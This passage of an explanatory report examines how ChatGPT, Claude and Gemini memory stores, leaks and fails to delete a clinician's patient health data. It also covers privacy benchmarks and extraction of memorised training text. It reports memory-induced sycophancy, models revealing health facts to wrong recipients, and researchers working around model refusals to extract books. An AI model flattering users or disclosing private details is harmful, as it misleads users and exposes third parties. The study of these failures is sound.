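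| After deleting a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Memory entries made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |

Claude's default is the most cautious of the three about health. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health among the sensitive subjects that Claude does not store unless the user turns on a setting. The setting does not save anything retroactively, and a notice appears each time Claude stores something sensitive. Claude never saves certain information to memory, even on request, such as government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

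This only partly protects the clinician's patient. Anthropic's wording refers to "your health", so it is unclear how the rule applies to somebody else's diagnosis in a work document. Claude also remembers people in the user's work, so it might save that the clinician is writing to a patient's daughter but leave out why the patient is ill. The rule covers memory but not the search of past chats, which has its own switch. A clinician on a paid plan could therefore ask about the pneumonia patient and get the HIV diagnosis back from the old conversation, even if Claude's memory doesn't mention it.

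Google takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when Memory is on, and suggests a temporary chat for anything it should not remember. Memory draws on the chats in Gemini Apps Activity, the user's stored record. The Keep Activity setting, which saves that record, is on by default for adults. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Memory as also on by default in the UK.

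None of the products gives the user a complete view of everything that might shape an answer. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory summary a high-level view, which may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". The summary could plausibly omit a patient's HIV status on those grounds while ChatGPT could still use it. The sources listed under an answer may also be incomplete. Google acknowledges that Gemini's label for saved information is sometimes wrong. Anthropic says Claude's list of topics contains everything in memory, which makes it easier to check, but the list does not include old chats that Claude can search.

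### What deletion leaves behind

Most of the difficulty in removing a detail comes from copies. The same diagnosis may be in a chat, in a saved memory made from that chat and in an uploaded file, and deleting one copy does not delete the others. In ChatGPT, the user's options work like this:

| What the user does | What changes | What can still bring the detail back |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The conversation goes | A saved memory made from it, files and connected apps |
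| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | The chat where the user mentioned the detail |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the detail less often | Every original source |
| Turns off Reference chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | Saved memories, and the chats if the user turns the setting on again |
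| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes, and memory stops | The chats, if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

The first two rows show why OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information. If the clinician deletes only the chat, m₃ can still go straight into the next prompt. If the clinician deletes only m₃, the note remains in the history, where the background process can find the diagnosis and put it into the summary again.

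Turning memory off has a similar weakness because it leaves the chats in place. ChatGPT stops using memories to personalise answers, but if the user turns memory back on months later, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The clinician might reasonably expect memory to start empty, especially after choosing an option with "delete" in its name.

Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the information, and neither does typing "forget the HIV" during a conversation. OpenAI promises only that the detail will come up less often. That may be enough for someone tired of hearing about an old hobby, but a clinician who must protect a diagnosis needs to delete the text.

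Claude follows different rules, which have recently changed. Under Anthropic's older memory, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes its contents from Claude's summary. In the new version, deleting a chat leaves its memory entries in place, so someone following older advice would still have to delete those entries separately.

Anthropic also offers two ways to turn memory off. Pausing keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them, and conversations held during the pause never enter memory, even after the user turns it back on. Resetting permanently deletes all memories, including those in projects. It does not delete the chats, so the clinician would also have to delete the old conversation or turn off past-chat search. A user who opted in to sensitive topics can reverse that choice, and Claude then removes the sensitive entries it has saved.

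Asking Claude to forget something can work better when the detail is in a stored memory than when it is in the current context. If the clinician tells Claude to forget a memory, the app can change the stored entry, and the change applies to the next conversation.

Deleting a chat has more effect in Gemini, where Google gives it as the way to stop Gemini from using information in a past chat. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat from the recent list also removes it from Gemini Apps Activity. But saved instructions remain until the user deletes them, as do emails and documents in connected apps.

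If a detail is also in a connected app, Google requires the user to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app to stop Gemini from using it. If the user does only one of these, Gemini can still find the detail in the app or an old chat. If the detail is in an email, deleting the email may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

### What a temporary chat prevents

A temporary chat is a conversation that stays out of the visible history and creates no memories. It can keep details shared in it from appearing in later conversations. The products differ on whether details from earlier conversations can appear in a temporary chat.

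For a temporary chat in ChatGPT, the user chooses "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message and cannot switch afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a personalised chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an unpersonalised one uses none of these. Neither creates or updates memories.

So if the clinician had pasted the woman's note into either kind of temporary chat, memory would not have carried her diagnosis into the letter two weeks later. But if the clinician had pasted the note into an ordinary chat and then written the letter in a temporary one, only the unpersonalised setting would have kept the stored diagnosis out, a difference the word "temporary" doesn't indicate.

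Saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT turns it into an ordinary one, even if it started without personalisation. If memory is on, ChatGPT may then use the whole conversation to personalise later answers, and it may also add uploaded files to the Library. A clinician who saves a chat only to keep a well-written summary would also save the patient's note that appears earlier in the chat.

Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it, and that Claude cannot find them later when searching past conversations. Claude can still see the personal preferences in the user's profile, including any diagnosis written there. Users cannot turn an incognito chat into an ordinary one, so they cannot save it by mistake.

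According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, Gemini's temporary chats also do not personalise answers or save anything for future personalisation. They work only with personal accounts, not work or school ones. All three companies keep copies of temporary chats for a limited time for purposes such as safety, but do not use them for memory.

Switching memory off for a single chat gives weaker protection. Claude users can do this before the first message, but the conversation stays in their history, where a later search can find it. Gemini gives some users a similar switch that keeps past chats, instructions and connected apps out of one conversation, but Google warns that the app still saves that conversation and may use it to personalise others. If a user turns the switch off halfway through a chat, the earlier part also stays in the context.

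ChatGPT's locked chats can cause the same confusion. ChatGPT does not use new messages in a locked chat to personalise ordinary chats, but it can use existing memories in the locked chat. Locking a chat also does not delete what ChatGPT already remembered from it. If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, ChatGPT can use the full conversation for memory.

### Safety notes that remain when memory is off

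OpenAI has one way of carrying information between conversations that the memory settings do not control. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

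The notes exist because a request that looks harmless on its own can be alarming in light of an earlier conversation. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations by the company, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

A potassium result or an HIV diagnosis falls outside that purpose. A ward note about a patient admitted after an overdose comes closer to it, and OpenAI's announcement gives no rule for distinguishing a clinician's account of a patient from a user's own crisis. If the system mistook the note for the user's own crisis, ChatGPT might become unexpectedly cautious in a later conversation. This could happen even if the user had turned off memory or chosen an unpersonalised temporary chat.

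### Removing one diagnosis from every source

OpenAI lists the places where a remembered detail can be but prescribes no order for clearing them. It makes sense to begin with the chats and files, since memory software could otherwise rebuild an entry from them. To remove the woman's HIV diagnosis, the clinician would need to take these steps:

1. Delete the original conversation and every other chat that mentions the diagnosis, including archived chats and those in projects. If memory has already brought the diagnosis into a later letter, that conversation is now a source as well.
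2. Delete uploaded notes, hospital charts and saved letters from the Library or from the project's files.
3. Disconnect any app that contains the diagnosis, such as an email account with the handover summary in it. If the clinician wants to keep the app connected, the email or document has to go, and the chatbot may take days to reflect the change.
4. Delete the diagnosis from saved memories, the memory summary and custom instructions in ChatGPT, from the topics and profile preferences in Claude, or from the saved instructions in Gemini. The settings page is the better place to do this, because typing "forget that my patient has HIV" into an ordinary chat would create another conversation containing the diagnosis.
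5. Wait a few days and check. In ChatGPT, the clinician can open a personalised temporary chat, which can use existing memories without creating new ones, and ask what it remembers about patients. In Claude, the list of topics is the place to look, since an incognito chat cannot see memory. In Gemini, the clinician can look through the remaining chats and saved instructions.

An answer from ChatGPT that leaves out the diagnosis does not prove that the diagnosis is gone, because another question might still bring it up. If the clinician cannot find every copy, it is safer to turn off memory and references to past chats and leave them off.

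## How often do chatbots use remembered details where they do not belong?

A chatbot can harm a user by bringing a stored detail, such as an HIV diagnosis, into an answer where it does not belong. Nobody has measured how often this happens in everyday use. The closest figures come from a laboratory test of 18 models, which used deliberately difficult cases to measure how often a memory from one part of a user's life distorted an answer about another. The median rate was 28% on the first try, and the best model's rate was 1.5%.

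### When a remembered detail belongs

Mentioning a diagnosis can be essential in one message and a serious breach of privacy in another, so a list of forbidden facts isn't enough. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging each flow of information by who receives it, for what purpose and under what expectations.

*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may be shared. In the ward example, the subject is the woman, the sender is the clinician, the information is a diagnosis, and the condition is that sharing it serves her care. Telling an HIV specialist is therefore proper, but telling her daughter the same thing is a breach.

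Suppose the woman has her own chatbot account, and its memory includes the diagnosis. If she asks whether a new medicine is safe for her, the chatbot should use the diagnosis, because HIV drugs interact with many others. If she asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, the letter should not mention it. A request for a ground-floor flat on medical grounds is harder to judge. The landlord may need to know that she has a health condition, but probably doesn't need to know which one.

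### Memories that intrude on unrelated questions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested models for two kinds of memory misuse. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one area of life influences an answer about another area where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to agree with or flatter the user when it should answer neutrally. The test has 200 samples of each kind. It also has 100 samples where memory helps answer the question, to identify models that look safe only because they ignore memory.

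Each sample has a question and 4 to 16 memories, with an average of 10. The model receives all the memories at once, along with instructions based on those of commercial products. In an invented example of leakage, the memories record that the user struggled at school and felt stupid there. The user asks why they have been forgetting appointments lately, and the model attributes this to their trouble at school when it should ask about sleep or medicines.

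Another model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered the leakage and sycophancy questions three times, and one failing answer was enough to fail the question. On that measure, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and just under 98% for sycophancy. The researchers also published single-try rates, which are closer to what a user who asks once would face.

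| Model | Leakage, one try | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one try | Sycophancy, any of three | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
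| Median of all 18 | 28.0% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

All the companies in the table have since released newer models, so the spread between models is more informative than any one score. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked fairly little and still used helpful memories almost every time, so a model doesn't have to ignore memory to avoid using it where it doesn't belong. Larger models did not reliably do better. Reasoning before answering reduced leakage in one model family but increased it in another.

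The worst combination was memories about education with a medical question, where the failure rate across all models was 61%, taking the lower end of the margin of error. This is the reverse of the clinician's problem, since memories about another subject spoil a medical answer. None of the four worst combinations the researchers name involves using a health memory to answer a question on another subject. For sycophancy, health had the lowest rate of the six subject areas, but it was still 89%, based on only 17 samples.

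In one recurring error, similar to mixing up two patients in one conversation, the model applies the user's own attributes to someone else in a similar position. The researchers call this "parallel world", and it occurred in 45% of the samples designed around it. For example, a clinician who once mentioned having asthma might get advice that assumes the patient has asthma.

### Why those rates run high

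The researchers searched for samples that make models fail. One model wrote a set of memories and a question, three others answered, and a judge scored how badly they failed. The software then wrote variations on the sets that had caused the worst failures and repeated the process. Because the samples were selected this way, their failure rate probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use.

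A second round tried the best candidates on three more models, and people then removed unnatural samples. Of 875 leakage candidates, 204 remained, and the final set has 200. In a comparison on 72 samples, the second round alone raised the average leakage rate by about 15 percentage points.

Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage cases are unusually hard, but argue that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real products. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the same kind of search produced both sets of cases. In their favour, models already failed 80 to 100% of the sycophancy samples before the second round, which added less than 3 percentage points to the failure rate.

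The judge also overcounted somewhat. In a check of 52 leakage answers, it flagged 25. A human annotator agreed with 17 of those and found three more that the judge had missed. In the sycophancy test, when five models answered without any memories, the judge still failed about 30% of their answers. Only the judge had access to the stored beliefs, so an answer that happened to agree with one could look like flattery.

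The memories themselves still caused most of the failures. When the researchers gave the models memories from other samples, leakage fell from 4–59.5%, depending on the model, to 2–20%. *OP-Bench* (2026), which uses a separate set of 1,700 test cases, also reports that models widely overuse personal details once they have a memory, even when the question does not call for them.

### Letters to landlords, lenders and employers

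The clinician's letter is a more serious problem than an odd answer on screen, because someone else will read it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by having models write messages on behalf of 10 fictional people to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a bank. The models had about 147 facts about each person in memory.

GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message while imitating three kinds of people: one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed, so the violations they counted were fairly clear. For a typical message, 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The remaining facts were too ambiguous to count.

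Some of the resulting messages included personal details that did not belong in them. A letter to a landlord negotiating a lease mentioned that the writer's nursing licence had been suspended, and when. A loan application included the applicant's weight loss, from 102 kg to 85 kg. A message to a financial aid office about changed finances gave the date on which a doctor had raised the dose of a blood pressure medicine. The published examples come from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B.

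The headline violation rates need careful reading. They give the share of facts that a model revealed at least once, over every message where the fact did not belong and five drafts of each message:

| Model | Facts revealed at least once where inappropriate | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
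| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

By the averages in the study, each fact had to stay out of about 26 messages, or 130 drafts. If a model has probability p of leaking a fact in any one draft, and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n drafts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 130, the result is 73%, which is higher than any model scored in the study. So even the model that scored 69% could be keeping any given fact out of the great majority of letters.

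A small chance of leaking each fact adds up, because each letter has 84 facts that should be left out. When GPT-5 wrote one draft of each letter, it had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one letter and 9.6% after 40. The 9.6% is about 14 of the 147 facts, or one new misplaced fact for every three letters. The leaks may have clustered in a few letters, but someone who used an assistant for a year of correspondence would probably have some.

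The models mostly picked the right subject but revealed too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and also included 14% of those it did not need. The clinician's reply to the daughter raises the same problem, because her mother's pneumonia and HIV are both health matters, but only the pneumonia belongs in the letter.

GPT-5 also leaked different facts in different drafts of the same message, so if the clinician checks one draft and then asks for another, the clinician needs to check the new one in full. Violations rose as the researchers added more irrelevant facts to memory, while the share of necessary facts in the messages stayed the same.

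### What training for helpfulness does

Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples from a particular job. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless-looking examples can make a model worse at withholding information it should not share.

The researchers created 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative, and in the other it asked the user first. Neither set of answers violated privacy, since a personal assistant may properly read its owner's files. The researchers then trained copies of the same models on each set and tested them on unrelated situations.

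After training on the answers that showed initiative, the models' privacy accuracy (the share of acceptable responses) fell by an average of 15% on CIMemories. It fell by 70% on PrivacyLens, a test with 493 scenarios in which the model uses software tools. Training on the answers that asked first changed accuracy by less than 1.5%. These percentages are relative, so a drop from 80% to 68% counts as 15%. They can't be added to the violation rates in the table above.

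Real training data had a similar but smaller effect. Training on empathetic conversations lowered accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20 to 24% in two models, and training on customer support chats lowered it by 17 to 19%. School maths problems had almost no effect. Scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2% after the same training, so a company running only that test would not notice the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

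If a hospital's supplier fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations with patients to make it warmer, the supplier would therefore need to repeat the privacy tests afterwards. The experiments used older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the small open model Llama-3-8B, and covered only the kind of fine-tuning that outside customers can do. It is not yet known whether providers' own training for helpfulness has the same effect.

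### What the tested remedies cost

When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with instructions that software had refined using failed answers. Under these instructions, the model had to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and avoid treating the user's opinions as fact. This gave a better balance than telling the model to ignore memory unless strictly necessary.

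A second approach changes what the model receives. An app can compare the wording of each memory with the question and pass on only close matches, or a second model can choose which memories to pass on. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, instead kept every memory but sorted the list under headings such as health, family and finance. In one version, the software could add its own headings.

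Both groups used the same test questions, but with different models, so the starting points differ:

| Remedy | Leakage, before and after | Failure to use helpful memories, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Only very close matches in wording (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| A second model selects memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Only fairly close matches in wording (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% |
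| Fixed headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → about 50% | 23% → 24% |
| Headings the software can add to (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56% → about 47% | 23% → 21% |

The strictest filter stopped all leakage but made memory nearly useless. Flexible headings were the only remedy that improved both measures in the table, but they reduced leakage only modestly, by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. They barely affected sycophancy, which stayed around 95%.

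Sorting memories under subject headings works when a memory clearly belongs under one of them. "Is treating a woman with pneumonia and HIV whose family does not know about the HIV" could go under work, health or family, and a letter to the patient's daughter touches all three. Hannoon and colleagues saw leakage persist in ambiguous cases like this. Sorting by subject also doesn't account for the recipient, and mentioning the HIV in this letter would be improper because the daughter doesn't know about it.

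Liu proposes a rule based on people instead. The software records who was present when it stored each memory, and later admits the memory only if everyone now present was there at the time:

V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and A is the set who were present at the original one. If the software can't determine who is present, it allows only public information into the context. In 79 artificial scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. This follows from the design, because software applies the rule before the model receives anything, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

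If an assistant were chatting with the clinician and the daughter together, the rule would keep the diagnosis out, because the daughter was not there when the clinician pasted the note. But when the clinician is alone and drafting a letter to the daughter, the rule allows the diagnosis, and she sees it when she opens the letter. To prevent this, the software would have to count the intended reader as present.

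### What real accounts and products show

Benchmarks give chatbots pre-written memories, but studies of real accounts show that chatbots do store such details, mostly without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health data, a broad category that includes diet and exercise as well as illness. But 3.6% of the conversations carried a high risk, for example because they combined a stigmatised condition with details that could identify someone.

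The chatbot saved more than 95% of the memory entries without an explicit instruction to remember. Dash, Zannettou and colleagues reported a similar figure, 96%, in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* for a mostly European and American group. Both studies detected instructions by searching for words such as "remember", so they could have missed unusual phrasings. Zaman and Hoque also found that memory entries tended to record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. A user who mentioned feeling low for a week might be recorded as having depression, and the chatbot would base later answers on that.

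The benchmarks also use realistic numbers of stored details. The 2,050 entries that Dash and colleagues studied came from 65 people, or about 32 each, which is between the 10 memories per question in one benchmark and the 147 per person in the other. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked, but about a third of the participants had such details in memory.

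For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. Posing as two invented people, they mentioned 83 personal facts in ordinary conversations, choosing unusual details that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. They then deleted the chats, left memory in place and checked what remained.

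ChatGPT kept 81% of the facts, including 91% of those about health, while Claude kept 31%. Direct questions about single facts recovered 31 percentage points more from ChatGPT than its memory page displayed. Claude had no such gap when the conversations contained no cue to remember. This fits the two companies' descriptions of what they show the user.

The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right value in 27% of answers to direct questions, Copilot in 24% and Replika in 13%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete some of what ChatGPT remembers, so some of the data may not have been deleted yet when ChatGPT was tested. Some correct answers could also have been lucky guesses about facts with few possible values, such as whether someone lives with a partner. Even so, a clinician who deletes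 a diagnosis and tests the chatbot two days later might see it again.

One experiment tested a situation similar to the letter to the daughter. Jarin and colleagues connected Gemini to email and had it write to an outside recipient, using prompts designed to draw out remembered facts. They counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. Gemini leaked facts at a rate of 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts (71%) leaked at least once. The leaked facts included emergency treatment after a miscarriage, severe anaemia and heavy drinking. Identifiers such as official numbers leaked much less often, at a rate of around 10%.

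Like the laboratory rates, these rates do not measure how often disclosure happens in everyday use, because the prompts were aimed at disclosure and the earlier conversations had contained cues to remember. The other four products did not send emails by themselves in the tests, so Gemini's result cannot be compared with theirs. The experiment does show that a product on sale in 2026 could send a remembered health detail to a third party, as models had done in the laboratory a year earlier.

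### The missing measurement

Laboratory and field studies have found that memories contain health details, that users asked chatbots to remember few of them, and that models sometimes pass them to the wrong reader. None has counted how often misplaced details appear in ordinary answers to real users. The field studies of donated chats examined what ChatGPT stored, but not how it later used that information. The product audit examined use, but with invented people and questions about the same facts being tested.

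In all of these tests, the memories describe the user, and the audit was designed to cover only facts about the account holder. Nobody has tested what a chatbot does when the user is a clinician and the stored diagnosis belongs to a patient. A model might be less likely to bring up the diagnosis where it doesn't belong because it concerns someone else, or more likely to because it looks like routine work.

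Donated chats could fill part of the gap, since the archives contain both the memory entries and the later answers. Researchers could search those answers for each stored health detail and judge whether it belonged there. They would still miss some cases, because ChatGPT now also draws on past chats through a background process, and an archive may not show everything the model received before answering.

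## Can typed details come back through training, or reach another user?

A detail that a clinician types can reach a stranger, but almost all documented cases come from links that users shared or from faults in the service. Medical articles usually warn instead that the model could learn the detail in training and repeat it to someone else. Researchers have extracted patient details from models they had trained on medical records, but nobody seems to have documented a detail from one user's chat reaching another user through training.

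A conversation does not change a model's weights. For a typed detail to reach another user through the weights, the provider has to later train a model on the conversation, the training has to leave the detail in the weights, and somebody has to type a prompt that brings it out. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical warning that language models may reveal sensitive information to third parties if someone has previously used it as input. Taken literally, this is wrong, because input alone is not enough, but the paper does mention that public chatbots typically log conversations for retraining.

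### From a conversation to training data

OpenAI may use prompts, answers, images and files from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It leaves out temporary chats unless the user saves them. By default, it also leaves out data from business, education and healthcare workspaces and data sent through its API.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar arrangement for personal Claude accounts. If the user allows it, Anthropic may add chats and coding sessions to its training data after removing details that identify a person. It excludes incognito chats even with the user's permission. Neither company explains in these documents how it chooses among the conversations it may use, or what share it uses.

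If the clinician pasted the woman's note into a hospital's business account, it would normally not be used for training, but it might be if the clinician used a personal account. De-identification should then remove her name and date of birth, but the text could still describe a woman with pneumonia and HIV whose family does not know.

### What it means for a model to memorise

A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the passage out by prompting. Both definitions come from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. For a passage y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p, the probability is a product with one factor per token:

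P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yℓ | p, y₁, …, yℓ₋₁)

A model can produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because ordinary text is often easy to guess. After "admitted with community-acquired", almost any model will continue with "pneumonia". Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on the last 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages. It correctly completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictability.

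A model can memorise a passage and still almost never produce it. Llama 3.1 70B's probability of producing a 50-token passage from a book only had to reach between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, to show that it had memorised the text. The lower figure corresponds to an average probability of 0.29 per token, which is high for an exact continuation of unseen prose. But at the lower probability, someone sampling answers would need about 10²⁷ attempts to see the passage once. The researchers call a passage "extractable" only if it would almost certainly come out within a realistic number of attempts, and this is the kind of memorisation that should concern the woman with HIV.

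### What makes memorisation more likely

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes that work and a follow-up, which found that memorisation increased with model size and with how often a passage was repeated. In 2023, another team showed that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT output training text.

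Providers have since added safeguards, which help but do not stop extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted text of well-known books from four commercial models. Most attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, but a few recovered nearly all of it. Two of the models produced the text only after the researchers had worked around their refusals. Famous books presumably occur many times in training data, in full copies and quotations, so the result is weak evidence about whether a ward note pasted once could be extracted.

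Medical text shows more clearly how model size and further training affect memorization. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a document and measured how often they continued it with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. On clinical guidelines, Llama 2 did so 1.2% of the time. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical text, did so 10.5% of the time with 7 billion weights and 21.8% with 70 billion.

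Later training did not reliably erase what a model had memorised. When the researchers trained the models further on new medical tasks, up to 87% of the content memorised in the extra medical training survived. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a lot of memorisation in Pythia, another family of models, happened early in training, so a passage can persist through much of the training that follows.

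### Models trained on patient records

An early attempt, in 2021, to recover patients' names and conditions from a model trained on hospital notes failed. The model, BERT, is an older type that fills in missing words and does not write long passages. Recent experiments with models that write text have been much more successful.

Li and colleagues used 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to train models to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable health information. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive content, such as family relationships and treatment details.

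In that kind of test, the person prompting the model already has part of a record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what someone with less information could recover. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on three passes through 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then gave it various facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

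Each score below is the chance that the model's output ranks a patient with the diagnosis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the person prompting the model knows | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with the name and some medicines | 0.67 | 0.59 |
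| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician's name and practice location | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The last row contains the details found in an appointment reminder, so a relative might well know all of them. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the HIV score with those details was about 0.5. The model had therefore learned the diagnoses from the patients' own records rather than inferring them from the prompt.

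The scores somewhat overstate how easy disclosure would be. They cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which for HIV was about a third on average. Nearly half the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with about 1% in the training data, so a correct disclosure was easier than it would be among ordinary patients. Of the copied tokens, 36% came from harmless standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings.

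The training also differed from what a chatbot provider does with conversations. The notes still included names and dates, which made the diagnoses recoverable. The researchers tested the model without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. That training might suppress such output or make the model more willing to answer probing questions. They present the result as proof that leakage can happen and do not estimate how often it does.

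### A detail that appears only once

The patients in that experiment had about 14 notes each, while the clinician on the ward pasted one note into one conversation. If all of a woman's notes in the experiment mentioned HIV, the model would have processed it about 42 times over three rounds of training. Clinicians also copy text from old notes into new ones, and 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes.

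A passage can be extracted from a model even if it appeared only once in the training data. Researchers call a passage "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it and it occurs in at most k training documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes that a low k is more worrying, since a name and phone number found in very few documents are more private than a common word. The study uses 100-token passages that each occur only once in the training data of a small open model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. Some of these may have near-copies elsewhere in the data, which an exact count would miss.

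The likelihood that a model will memorise any one passage is poorly known. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Those figures include repeated text, which models memorise more readily, so the rate for a passage that occurs once is presumably lower. The rate could be higher for a patient's note that a clinician pastes in every morning for two weeks with slight updates, because near-copies increase memorisation almost as much as exact repetition.

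Someone would also have to ask the right question. A stranger who types "tell me about a patient with pneumonia" gives the model almost nothing to match. A relative could include the woman's name and date of birth, the most useful prompt, but that wouldn't help if the provider had removed both from the training copy. No published test seems to have measured this for conversations that a provider collected from its users.

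### Why training cannot explain yesterday's detail

A provider trains a model on a fixed collection of text before releasing it. If the clinician typed the detail after the provider closed that collection, training cannot have put it into that model.

Suppose the clinician pastes the note on December 1, 2026 into a chatbot whose model came out in November. On December 2, in the same account, an answer mentions the woman's HIV. Because the model was released before the note was pasted, the detail must have come from the context. In a new conversation, that means it came from memory, a search of past chats, or a file or connected app.

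If HIV comes up instead in a stranger's conversation on December 2, the most likely explanation is coincidence. Pneumonia is a well-known complication of HIV, so a chatbot may connect the two for any user. But a match on her name, date of birth and potassium of 5.9 would suggest a fault in the service or a shared copy of the conversation.

An exact match can mislead, because someone who searches for the right prompt can sometimes make a model output a sentence it was never trained on. Cooper and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B, getting it to output a remark that a basketball player made at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

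The timing argument applies only to models trained before the user typed the detail. A note that the clinician typed in 2024 could be in the training data of a model released in 2026. An app may also switch to a newer model without the user noticing, so the argument depends on when the provider gathered the current model's training data, which users often cannot find out.

### What opting out changes

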